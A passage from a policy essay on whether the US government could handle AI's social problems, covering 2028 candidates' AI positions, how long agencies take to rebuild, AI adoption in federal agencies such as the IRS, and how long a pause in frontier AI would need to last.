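Some candidates' positions have already shifted. On 23 August, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that likely Democratic contenders were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a day, at least 22 elected officials had responded by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). Several were possible candidates, and all but three were Democrats.

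The odds in this table come from a commenter on Herd's post, who took them from prediction markets some months before the midterms.

| Possible candidate | Chance of winning the presidency | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R) | 22% | Thinks heavy regulation would help China and let big AI companies shut out small ones |
| Marco Rubio (R) | 13% | Had said almost nothing about AI, but favours a hard line on China |
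| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | 13% | Would ban new data centres until Congress passes a long list of laws, and all exports of AI chips until other countries meet the same list |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | 11% | Has pressed the White House to require screening of DNA orders, as a guard against AI-assisted biological weapons |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | 9% | As governor of California, vetoed a safety bill in 2024, then signed the milder SB 53 and two more bills in September 2026 |
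| Pete Buttigieg (D) | Under 5% | Says AI threatens humanity and wants federal rules like those for nuclear energy or aviation |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Under 5% | Wants a federal AI agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |

The election could therefore make a large difference to political will. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse", whereas Khanna would make it a crime to release a model without a certificate. Vance's suspicion has some basis, since rules that a large company can easily afford may ruin a small one. Herd also notes that Vance has publicly changed his mind on several important issues.

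Sincere worry about AI and restrictive policy don't always go together. Ocasio-Cortez has the most restrictive proposal in the table, but the commenter reports that she calls AI a bubble and dismisses the idea that it could threaten human survival. Voters who follow Herd's recommendation to choose a candidate who shares their fears might reject the one who would slow AI the most.

The response to Coxon also suggests that if Democrats become the party of AI regulation, Republicans may start to oppose it for that reason alone. Another commenter on Herd's post thinks it would be bad for AI safety if a presidential candidate even mentioned it in a speech. A Republican president elected after a campaign in which AI regulation was a partisan issue might be less willing to act on AI than Trump was in June 2026.

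A president who shared Khanna's or Buttigieg's goals would need Congress to pass a law creating the regulator, and would then have to staff it.

### How long agencies take to rebuild

Lewis thinks that rebuilding would bring some quick improvements, but that many effects might not fully appear for ten to fifteen years. Agencies have to find, hire and train people, then wait while they gain experience. Changing procedures should take from a few months to a few years, because it requires agreements between agencies or formal rulemaking. Lewis doesn't estimate how long equipment would take. An agency can wait a long time if it has to invite bids and award a new contract, but the wait is shorter if it already has an arrangement with an experienced supplier.

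If a new administration started rebuilding in January 2029, then by Lewis's estimate the full benefit of new staff would arrive between 2039 and 2044. Americans would vote for president two or three more times before then. If, for illustration, each election had an even chance of producing an administration that cut the agencies again, the chance of avoiding new cuts would be 25 percent over two elections and about 12 percent over three.

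Lewis's estimates of recovery time are an expert's judgment, not measurements, and he was writing mainly about foreign policy. A senior diplomat relies on decades of relationships with foreign officials, and no private company does the State Department's job. But companies and non-profit evaluators already employ people who test frontier AI models, and a government that paid enough could hire some of them within months. CAISI might therefore recover much faster than Lewis's estimate suggests. State unemployment offices would probably take longer, because they need new software and simpler rules as well as people.

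Hiring experts helps only if an agency knows what to do with them. Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America*, gave an example in Statecraft's panel discussion *How to Build State Capacity*. When the Biden administration pressed agencies to recruit AI specialists, she said, they replied that they had no idea what to use AI for because they didn't understand how their own systems worked. Pahlka thinks agencies first need managers who are each responsible for a particular service. CAISI should have less trouble using experts because it has a clear job.

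### Two agencies that recovered and then relapsed

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the national response to disasters, performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, recovered, and then failed again in Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The recovery and the collapse both happened within thirteen years, about as long as Lewis allows for new staff to have their full effect, and many employees could have worked at FEMA during both storms. This suggests that leadership and organisation can change an agency's performance, for better or worse, faster than hiring can.

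The timing fits the cyclical reading fairly well. Andrew struck in the last year of George H. W. Bush's presidency, FEMA recovered under Bill Clinton, and it failed under George W. Bush. But some hurricanes are harder to deal with than others, so comparing two responses is a crude way to measure capacity.

Lewis, citing a history of Katrina, explains that vacancies slow a government down because junior officials with nobody in post to approve a commitment pass the decision up to senior officials who are already overworked. A president can fix that by filling the posts, which is quicker than fixing a shortage of experience. A harder problem is that an emergency agency is seldom tested, so its leaders may not learn that it has declined until the next disaster. A team responsible for shutting down an escaped AI model would have the same problem.

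The IRS shows how quickly money can add staff. After the 2022 funding law, it grew by about 800 people a month for roughly two and a half years. In the first half of 2025 it shrank at least five times as fast, losing over 4,000 people a month.

The IRS's growth shows that a president and Congress that agree can enlarge an agency substantially within one term, which counts against the most pessimistic view of rebuilding. But the new employees had little time to gain experience before the cuts, and the agency's equipment has taken far longer to improve than its staff numbers. Lewis reports that the IRS has been trying to replace its old computer system for thirty-five years.

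Samuel Hammond, an economist on the panel with Pahlka, said that the person moving the IRS's main taxpayer file from 1960s code to a modern programming language had to stop when his contract expired, and went to work at the Social Security Administration. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a project can depend on one person. A new president wouldn't necessarily know that the person had left.

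### Whether crises build capacity

Sitaraman thinks only a large disruption could reverse the decline of the American state. A crisis is the kind of disruption most likely to matter for AI. Abraham Lincoln's Republicans built up the state to fight the Civil War, as Franklin Roosevelt's Democrats did to fight the Depression. On a smaller scale, the 2008 financial crisis led Congress to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation.

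Some of this building was very fast. In The UnPopulist's *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?*, a debate with the economist Tyler Cowen, Francis Fukuyama says that the United States built the Hoover Dam and the Golden Gate Bridge and brought electricity to much of the upper South within three or four years in the 1930s. Hammond's example is the effort that became the Manhattan Project. The scientist Vannevar Bush proposed it in a two-page memo to Roosevelt, who approved it in 14 days.

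Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *Special Edition* (2026) that AI will be the top issue of the 2028 election, and that no peacetime presidential race since Roosevelt's first in 1932 has taken place amid so large a transformation. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the next president sees AI, and the midterm polls don't yet support the claim that AI will be voters' top issue. Lehane also leaves out how late the New Deal came. Roosevelt took office more than three years after the crash of 1929, when the Depression had already ruined millions of people.

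These examples are a selective sample, because people remember the crises that produced lasting institutions and forget the rest. The same bias affects the sociologist Charles Tilly's remark, which Sitaraman quotes, that "war made the state". Many states lost wars and disappeared, so they are missing from the successes. To find out how often crises build capacity, someone would have to start with a list of crises and check what each government could do ten years later.

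The recent American record is mixed. The September 2001 attacks led to the Department of Homeland Security, which Krause and Lewis found functioned poorly for most of the next two decades. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the second Trump administration has tried to close. Covid-19 led to Operation Warp Speed, but Pahlka says almost none of the problems with state unemployment systems have since been fixed. New Jersey did a great job and a couple of other states improved a little, but the rest mostly paid contractors for more of the same kind of work.

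Hammond and Pahlka explain that failure differently. Hammond thinks the pandemic wasn't bad enough to force deeper reform, and that a world war would still bring out the country's ability to build ships and drones in huge numbers. Pahlka thinks reformers had no agreed model to put in place when the opportunity came. If Hammond is right, only a terrible AI disaster would produce a capable government. Pahlka's explanation implies that a moderate disaster could be enough if reformers had good plans ready.

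Either explanation is a problem for the case for delay. Advocates want a delay partly so that the government can improve before AI causes a disaster. But if the government improves only after disasters, a successful delay would remove the pressure to improve. They would need another source of pressure, such as a disaster unrelated to AI or a small AI accident that frightened people without doing much harm.

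Sitaraman's other two kinds of disruption are backlash and generational change. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected that Democrats would gain seven Senate seats and control of the chamber, so the midterms could be the start of a backlash against the administration's cuts. But people who vote against a president's party because of prices aren't necessarily asking for better-run agencies.

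Sitaraman observes that American policy has tended to shift every thirty to forty years, with deeper changes roughly every sixty to eighty. He admits that historians define these periods in hindsight. More than ninety years have passed since the New Deal began, so either a deep change is overdue or the pattern doesn't hold.

### What left and right already agree on

Statecraft chose Hammond to represent the right and Pahlka the left, and recorded them before Trump's second term. They mostly agreed. Both thought that officials work under too many rules, construction permits take too long, and reforms get weaker as they pass through Congress and the agencies.

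Pahlka's best example concerns the satellites behind GPS. A 1990s law required agencies to plan how they would manage technology. Officials then wrote guidance suggesting a certain kind of software for connecting systems. The Defense Department and the Air Force each repeated the suggestion in their own plans, and by the time it reached a contract, it had become a requirement that everyone believed came from Congress. The extra software was so complicated that it disrupted communication between the satellites and the ground, and the Air Force had to ship the satellites with their old software.

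Hammond described how Congress weakens reforms. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, helped propose a new technology arm at the National Science Foundation, with about $100 billion to spend on applied research. Former heads of the foundation and university presidents wrote articles warning that it would destroy the foundation's mission. Congress instead passed a modest increase in support for science that left the old grant system mostly unchanged.

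They also agreed that a government can't work well if managers can't dismiss people, but they disagreed on the remedy. Hammond supported Schedule F, Trump's plan to let presidents remove career officials in policy roles much more easily, because it would bring in new people. He pointed out that in Canada a governing majority can close ministries and open new ones. Pahlka objected that Schedule F includes no system for judging how well officials do their jobs and would make them afraid to tell leaders what the science says. She also blamed the left for offering no credible alternative.

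Pahlka compared the parties to the two women in the Judgment of Solomon, except that both would rather kill the baby than let the other have it. Each party weakens the government so that its opponents can't use it, then finds that it can't use it either. The same thing could happen with an AI regulator. A Democrat might not want Trump's appointees to decide which models a company may release, and a Republican might feel the same about Ocasio-Cortez's. That would make it hard to pass a law even if most members of Congress thought the country needed one.

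### Rebuilding the civil service

Lewis proposes to rebuild state capacity by cutting the paperwork that elected officials impose on agencies, publishing regular figures on staffing and results, having agencies provide more services directly so that voters notice them, and recruiting better. He thinks the federal government mostly recruits poorly, with exceptions such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the Government Accountability Office. Bright graduates find it easier to join a consulting firm that works for the government than to join the government itself.

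Sitaraman suspects that the forces that weakened the state would also stop leaders from adopting a plan to strengthen it. A Congress that can't pass ordinary laws is unlikely to pass thorough civil service reform. Lewis himself says hiring people wouldn't remove the conditions that let capacity decay.

The best reply is that the government can respond to AI before the whole civil service recovers. Congress could make the government much better at testing frontier models without improving the rest of it. Even the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs is tiny by federal standards. But responding to mass unemployment would require many federal and state agencies to improve together.

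### Removing procedural obstacles

Supporters of what they call abundance want the country to build more homes, power lines and factories, and think that permits, zoning and other procedures are the main obstacles. One of them, the journalist Ezra Klein, coined the phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" for programmes that pile extra goals onto every project. For instance, the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories came with conditions about employee benefits and share buybacks.

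Sitaraman has two main doubts about subsidies with few conditions. Companies may keep the money, which would increase inequality and perhaps provoke a backlash. They would also have more reason to lobby for subsidies that no longer served the country, and so to capture the officials who grant them. He adds that early figures suggested Biden's programmes were getting things built despite their conditions.

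These are good objections to paying companies and deregulating them at the same time, but they don't apply to another part of the programme. Fukuyama argues that the federal bureaucracy is itself over-regulated. An agency must follow the federal purchasing rules even to buy a computer, and its staff get into trouble for breaking a rule but get little reward for a good result. Loosening those rules would help CAISI buy computing power or hire a specialist without giving anyone a subsidy. It would carry some risk of favouritism, which many of the rules exist to prevent.

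Fukuyama and Cowen disagree about whether the government can already get around its own rules when it needs to. After an accident closed part of Interstate 95 in Pennsylvania, officials told Governor Josh Shapiro that the normal permits would take six months to a year. Shapiro suspended many of the rules and reopened the road within two weeks. Fukuyama says that some of this was illegal and that "you cannot run a government by exception". Cowen thinks the exceptions, including Operation Warp Speed and new defence technology, matter most.

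Cowen may have the better argument about a sudden AI emergency, because officials would need to do one urgent thing quickly. Fukuyama's point applies more to the years of routine work before and after an emergency, such as inspecting companies or paying benefits. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also government by exception, and it left companies unsure what the rules were.

Removing rules is also slow. Pahlka interviewed an official who spent Trump's first term trying to remove requirements that health providers use fax machines. The team would delete a requirement, and two years later it would reappear because another rule still referred to it. Pahlka hopes AI could trace all those references.

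### A smaller state

Many conservatives want the government to do less, and think it would then do its remaining work better. Elected leaders could supervise a smaller state more closely, and its officials would have fewer competing goals. The legal scholar Aaron Nielson, whom Sitaraman quotes, argues that realistic reforms don't have to weaken the government and could make its policies better and fairer. Pahlka, who is on the left, credits the right with trying to make government focus.

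Sitaraman replies that the programme is decline by design, since it aims to reduce what the state regulates and provides. He also doubts that it would produce a small state, because its supporters want more capacity for deportations and security. He predicts that the American state would lose much of its ability to regulate and provide welfare but have strong powers of policing and surveillance.

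A supporter could answer that Sitaraman counts any withdrawal from a task as a loss of capacity, which settles the argument by definition. If capacity means the ability to carry out what the government decides to do, a government that decides to do less and does it well has not lost capacity. The fair test is whether the remaining work improves. The Department of Veterans Affairs decided a record number of disability claims with a shrinking staff, which counts in the programme's favour, but the turnover at CAISI counts against it.

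Even if the programme worked, it would prepare the government for only some of AI's problems. A state with strong security agencies might deal well with cyberattacks and stolen models, but it would have little to offer people whose occupations had disappeared. It would also have more of the tools a leader could use to abuse AI, and fewer independent regulators to object.

### Two other futures and what leaders would have to do

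Sitaraman describes two more directions the state could take. In a crony state, officials favour the leader's family and allies. He sees signs of this in President Trump's ties to billionaires and the firing of inspectors general, who look for waste and corruption inside agencies. The administration defends such dismissals in general by arguing that officials should answer to the elected president. An AI regulator in a crony state might have plenty of staff and still let an ally's company release a dangerous model.

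In an antimonopoly state, the government would break up or closely regulate dominant companies and provide more services itself. Sitaraman thinks this would be best for state capacity, because it requires professional regulators and public officials. He isn't neutral, since he has written books in favour of these policies, but he acknowledges that they lack political support. Both parties have taken a new interest in antitrust cases, but not in regulating whole industries or having the government provide more services. Public anger at AI companies could change that, since the candidates who want to license frontier models are already proposing to regulate an industry.

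Sitaraman thinks leaders would have to prepare their reforms before taking office and put them ahead of other policies, whatever direction they chose. They would also have to act fast enough for voters to see results before the next election, and let agencies carry out the work instead of running it from the White House.

Some planning has begun. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported in November that a Democratic group was looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028. But it is easier to write an agenda that voters like than to plan who will staff an agency and what it will buy.

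Quick results are harder to deliver, because Lewis expects the main benefits of hiring to appear long after the next election. Leaders could start with faster changes, such as filling vacant posts and simplifying procedures, and hope to stay in office long enough for the slower ones to take effect. Delegation may be hardest of all with AI. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, and a future president who saw AI as the most dangerous issue of the day would be tempted to do the same.

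## Whether AI will strengthen or weaken the government

Lewis's estimate that agencies need ten to fifteen years to recover depends on how long people take to learn their jobs. If AI can do part of those jobs, agencies might recover much sooner, but AI could also give them far more to do. A forecast of state capacity that leaves AI out could therefore be badly wrong in either direction, even if it is right about elections, budgets and hiring.

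Suppose AI lets each clerk in an unemployment office process twice as many claims, but also helps fraudsters file so many fake ones that the office receives three times as many claims as before. The office processes twice as many claims, but its capacity relative to the number it receives has fallen by a third.

### Where AI could add capacity

Much of the government's work is reading, writing and checking documents, which AI does well. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). That official's job is to get staff to use AI, so the estimate may be too high. Even if every federal employee saved two hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on more work, a workforce that had shrunk by 11 percent would still do about 6 percent less than before.

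The gains could be larger where AI does more than help people write. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, Forethought) imagines systems that look for early signs of market manipulation, check whether companies obey export controls, and find conflicts between proposed and existing laws. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) suggests that AI could do a first reading of applications for Social Security disability benefits, since about 30,000 Americans die each year waiting for a decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs already lists 367 AI systems, some of which help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). These benefits systems may have helped the department decide a record number of claims with fewer staff.

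AI can also help inspectors decide where to look, but somebody has to act on what it finds. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a tax department used AI to identify fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process.

### Replacing old software

The fastest known example of AI replacing a large program comes from a private company. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs that people download more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines. Anthropic's Claude rewrote it in 11 days in May 2026 under Sumner's supervision.

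Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns in the code, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Whenever one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others checked it for mistakes. Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, worked with either language, so Sumner could see whether the new version behaved like the old one. Willison notes that the computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which benefits from the publicity, but Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June, so a bad rewrite would have been hard to hide.

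The IRS has had much more trouble with its Individual Master File, the system that holds individual taxpayers' accounts. GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) found that the agency had been trying to replace it for well over a decade. The IRS had just suspended two essential parts of that work, which left its 2030 target in doubt. In 2024 it decided to delay switching to a new processing engine until after the next filing season. The delay would cost up to $70 million (GovExec, *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024), which is more than 400 times the computing bill for Bun.

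The IRS started using the new engine in 2025, but GovExec's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that the work is unfinished. A few months into Trump's second term, the agency paused its modernisation to rethink it. Its leaders wanted to use AI to convert the old code and hoped to finish most of the work within two years. More than a year later, they had not given GAO the details. The IRS also lost 31 percent of its IT staff during 2025. One remaining IT employee complained that leaders were "shoving AI at us" without providing the right tools.

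| | Bun | Individual Master File |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the code | Begun in 2021 | 1960s |
| Time to replace | 11 days | Well over a decade, still unfinished |
| Known cost | About $165,000 of computing | Up to $70 million for one postponement |
| Other systems involved | Outside programs that run on Bun | Hundreds of other IRS applications |
| Likely result of a serious error | Users go back to the old version | Late or wrong refunds for many taxpayers |

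Michael Faulkender, who ran the IRS for several months in 2025, thinks the agency will finish modernising its IT by 2028. In Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, he admits that the IRS spent 35 years being "five years away" from modernisation, but argues that AI can now interpret the old programming languages, so the IRS can keep old code that works and concentrate on connecting its systems. An employee on the phone may now have to search about 18 of these systems to reconstruct one tax return. Keeping the working code seems a sensible way to avoid a risky rewrite, though the IRS would still need people who can tell when the AI has misinterpreted it.

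### What AI leaves in place

Programming is only part of a federal software project. If a five-year project spent one year on programming and four on contracts, approvals, data and testing, AI that did the programming instantly would shorten it only to four years.

Testing would be harder for the IRS than it was for Sumner. Someone has to establish what the old system does, including anything its programmers never wrote down. The safest test would probably be to run the old and new systems side by side through a whole filing season and compare the results. AI could write many of the tests, but this comparison would still take the full season.

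AI also can't use records that are still on paper. The IRS spent $61 million on its own system for scanning tax forms, scrapped it in April 2025, and hired contractors instead. By the May 2025 deadline, they had scanned only about 5 percent of the 9.8 million paper forms in the project, according to National Taxpayers Union's *From Lags to Glitches the IRS Struggles to Go Paperless*. The contractors were not ready for filing-season volume, so the IRS had to take back some of the work. FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay* reports that the agency's backlog grew from 1.9 million to 2.4 million items between the start of the 2026 filing season and the end of February.

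Buying and approving software takes time too. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) explains that under federal security law, agencies are supposed to choose the relevant protections from a list of about 300, but cautious officials often demand all of them. This can add months or years and leaves less time for testing. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) adds that agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Getting approval to survey the public about a new service can take another six to nine months.

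Legal duties can slow agencies down even when each one sounds reasonable. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for public consultation, a way to appeal an AI system's decisions, and a right to opt out. Pahlka points out that these requirements, read literally, would have covered the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s. Trump has revoked that order, but older laws on privacy, purchasing and paperwork remain. AI could fill in many of the forms these laws require, but only Congress or an agency's leaders can decide that a form is unnecessary. Some of the requirements also protect people from serious mistakes.

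### Whether the government is falling behind

Vaintrob argued in April 2025 that the federal government was adopting AI more slowly than the private sector and that the gap would probably grow. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using it less than most Americans. Vaintrob thought companies that used AI well would earn more and learn from experience, which would help them use the next models better, while government would still have old computers, slow purchasing and staff who gain little by taking risks.

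Part of that evidence is now out of date. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports Gallup polling from the last quarter of 2025, when 43 percent of public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 17 percent in mid-2023. The figure for private employees was 41 percent. But private employees were still more likely to use AI frequently (25 percent to 21 percent) and to say that their organisation had a clear plan for it (53 percent to 37 percent).

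The comparison makes government look somewhat better than it should, because public employees are more likely to work at desks. It also combines federal workers with state and local ones. AI use has kept rising, and by the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of all American workers used AI in their jobs, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

The federal government's reported use of AI is growing fast from a low base. Agencies must list their AI "use cases", such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting claims. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before. Brookings calculates a rise of only 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the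 US federal government* (2026).

The number of reported AI use cases is a poor measure of capacity. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and the Defense Department doesn't have to report at all. Large agencies accounted for 76 percent of the total, averaging 211 each, while small agencies averaged five, but a small agency with one excellent system could gain more than a large one with 200 pilots.

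For the dangers that worry Vaintrob, how government compares with the companies it must regulate matters more than how it compares with an average company. Those companies can use their best models before anyone else. For example, Sumner rewrote Bun with a version of Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. At the time, federal agencies were under orders from Trump to stop using Anthropic's models.

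### Adopting AI too slowly and too fast

Vaintrob thinks a government without good AI tools would be unable to understand or supervise AI companies, which would end up regulating themselves. It would also depend on those companies for advice and software, which would give them more influence over it. Power could also shift within government towards whichever agencies learned to use AI first.

Slow adoption could also lead to reckless adoption later. If a cyberattack or terrorist attack exposed an agency's weakness, leaders might order it to install advanced AI in a hurry. By then the models would be more capable and more dangerous to use untested, and there might be fewer companies to buy them from. Officials who had never used simpler systems would have little idea what to check. People who controlled the new systems might change how the systems behaved or use them to get sensitive data.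 Vaintrob therefore recommends hiring technical staff and modernising data now, and preparing teams of outside experts who could join the government in an emergency.

One objection is that the government lacks the will to regulate AI more than it lacks AI tools. An agency that relies on a company's models may become less willing to restrict them, and federal purchases give AI companies more money to speed up their research. The events of June 2026 partly support this objection. Once the government wanted to hold back two companies' models, it did so without much AI of its own. But CAISI then took up to two weeks to test a single model, so better tools would have helped.

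The worry about revenue is weaker, because private customers and investors supply far more money than the federal government does. Dependence is a more serious problem, as Vaintrob acknowledges. An agency could reduce it by buying from several companies and employing people who can judge the products, but it would have to do so before it came to rely on any one company.

### When nobody has time to check

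People who want government to use AI safely often say that a person should stay "in the loop" and review what the AI does. At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called this "untenable". Rojas said that after the cuts "we just don't have the resources anymore", and that agencies would have to let AI tools do the work and report back.

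Rojas would still limit AI agents by giving them as little access as possible and continuously monitoring the department's networks. Rojas also wanted more national regulation of AI. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view on human review, comparing AI to a gun in a child's hands, for which the adult who supplied it remains responsible. Will's article reports what officials said at one event, so it doesn't establish that the Agriculture Department has stopped reviewing decisions about farm loans or food benefits.

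But the problem Rojas described is real. If an AI system decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Checking every case would take 200 reviewers, each handling 50 cases a day. Ten reviewers could check a 5 percent sample, which would give managers a good estimate of the error rate but catch only about five of the mistakes. The people affected by the other 95 would have to notice the errors and appeal.

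Federal agencies are supposed to publish their safeguards for "high-impact" systems, meaning those that form the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have protections they failed to report, but outsiders can't tell. A mistaken decision could harm the government as well as the people it affects. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to help select cases for checks, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

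Vaintrob expected a crisis to cause rushed adoption of AI, but staff cuts could also cause it, because an agency that loses staff has more reason to automate and fewer people to do it carefully.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the narrow corridor in two ways. They use AGI to mean AI that is at least as able as people at every kind of decision. They name both outcomes after Leviathan, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's word for the state.

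In one scenario, the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan", which uses AI to enforce every rule and needs fewer officials who might refuse an order. A single AI system might also do most of the work now divided among many offices with their own experts and habits, so whoever controlled the system would control all of the agencies.

In the second, the state becomes an "absent Leviathan" because AGI spreads quickly to companies, criminals and private citizens while agencies carry on as before. Regulators can't follow what AI-run firms do, and courts and benefit offices receive far more cases than they can handle. People might then turn to private companies for security or to settle disputes, and see less reason to pay taxes or obey officials. The state would still formally exist but lack the legitimacy it needs to govern.

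AI could both strengthen and weaken the government if it widened the gap between strong security agencies and weak civilian ones. Vaintrob reports that the Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Civilian use cases are more evenly split between law enforcement and health care. Brookings counts 256 that support law enforcement, listed by the Justice and Homeland Security departments, and 255 for health care, listed by Veterans Affairs and the health department.

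Bullock and colleagues wrote before much of the recent progress in AI, and the two dangers they describe are possibilities, not forecasts. They recommend avoiding both with strong technical safeguards, privacy-protecting technologies, and institutions in which people keep meaningful control.

### Farrell's objection to replacing officials

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think Bullock and colleagues misunderstand bureaucracy. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they criticise the idea that an agency is a machine for carrying out orders from the top and that AI could run it with fewer distortions. Officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that nobody can measure on the same scale. During the Depression, the public works agency had to choose between projects that would stimulate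 the economy and projects that would help the unemployed immediately. A computer can find the best way to reach a stated goal, but it can't discover how much one goal is worth compared with another.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect officials to manipulate AI systems the way they manipulate statistics. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials inflated the figures. If leaders use an AI system to assess their subordinates instead, the subordinates can write documents designed to get a good rating.

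Their doubts about the technology itself look less convincing. They argue that language models become less coherent the longer they reason, yet Claude kept a very large software project going for 11 days, with other copies of Claude checking its work. The argument about goals doesn't depend on how capable AI is. It gives a reason to want someone accountable for the choice, but it doesn't prove that AI would choose worse than human officials, who have no objective way to weigh goals either.

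Farrell and Shalizi believe that hopes for AGI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), though they accept that the cuts had many other causes. Soon after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to the project whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. AI did improve enormously by 2026, but the IRS has not managed to use it to replace the programmers it lost. An agency that dismisses experts before it has a working system to replace them loses capacity immediately, even if the forecast about AI is right.

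In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes DOGE from reformers of the left and centre-right who also want a more effective government. DOGE's supporters wanted officials, or the AI that replaced them, to respond to the elected president. The reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public and to correct their leaders' mistakes. AI could help with either aim, so two governments with the same tools might use them very differently.

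### Whether a delay would also slow the government's tools

Slowing frontier AI would eventually slow improvements in the tools that agencies could use, but it might not affect them for some time, because most agencies are far behind the frontier. Suppose an agency always uses models that are three years old, and all frontier development stops at the start of 2027. The agency would then be using models from 2024, and could keep moving to newer ones until 2030.

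| Illustrative case | Newest models | Models the agency uses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 without a delay | 2030 | 2027 | 3 years |
| 2030 with a delay since 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| 2033 without a delay | 2033 | 2030 | 3 years |
| 2033 with a delay since 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | None |

In 2030 the agency has the same tools with or without the delay, but with the delay it is no longer behind everyone else. By 2033 it has missed three years of improvements to its tools because of the delay. It may still be better off relative to the problems it faces, since companies and criminals don't have newer models either. A delay no longer than the agency's lag therefore looks helpful, while a longer one gives up some of the agency's absolute capacity in order to keep the problems manageable.

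Agencies could probably do much more with existing models, since about half of the listed use cases had not even reached a pilot. Private employers have the same problem. Gallup found that in May 2026 only 14 percent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there.

A delay would be less favourable for agencies that need the newest tools. CISA has to defend networks against whatever tools attackers use, and CAISI may need advanced AI to test advanced AI. A delay that worked worldwide would also hold back attackers, but under one that bound only American companies, foreign companies could build better tools than those CISA relies on. An exemption for government use would avoid this problem, but it would give officials AI that nobody outside government could match.

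The problems would also grow during a delay, because companies and criminals would keep finding new uses for the models they already had. Agencies would have to adopt AI faster than others found ways to cause trouble with it. The table is based on agencies adopting it at their usual pace, but they might slow down. Brookings found only 160 advertisements for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report, compared with 318 that mentioned AI skills in 2024 alone.

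## How long a delay would have to last to reach a better government

The political case for delay is that a later government would handle AI's social problems better than the present one, so the length of the delay matters. Officials could write an emergency plan in a few weeks, and Americans will elect another president in about two years. Fully rebuilding the agencies might take ten to fifteen years, if Lewis is right.

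| Length of delay | What could change | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days between models | Emergency plans, draft orders, a few hires | The president, the law, the size of agencies |
| About two years, to January 2029 | The president and senior officials, perhaps the law | The experience of staff, old computer systems |
| Ten to fifteen years | Staff, procedures and equipment | The risk that a later president cuts the agencies again |

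If rebuilding starts only in January 2029, a delay that began now would have to last twelve to seventeen years to see it finished.

Part of the government will change much sooner. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could hold hearings on AI and offer CAISI more money, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

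### How much time Amodei's wait would add

Under Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

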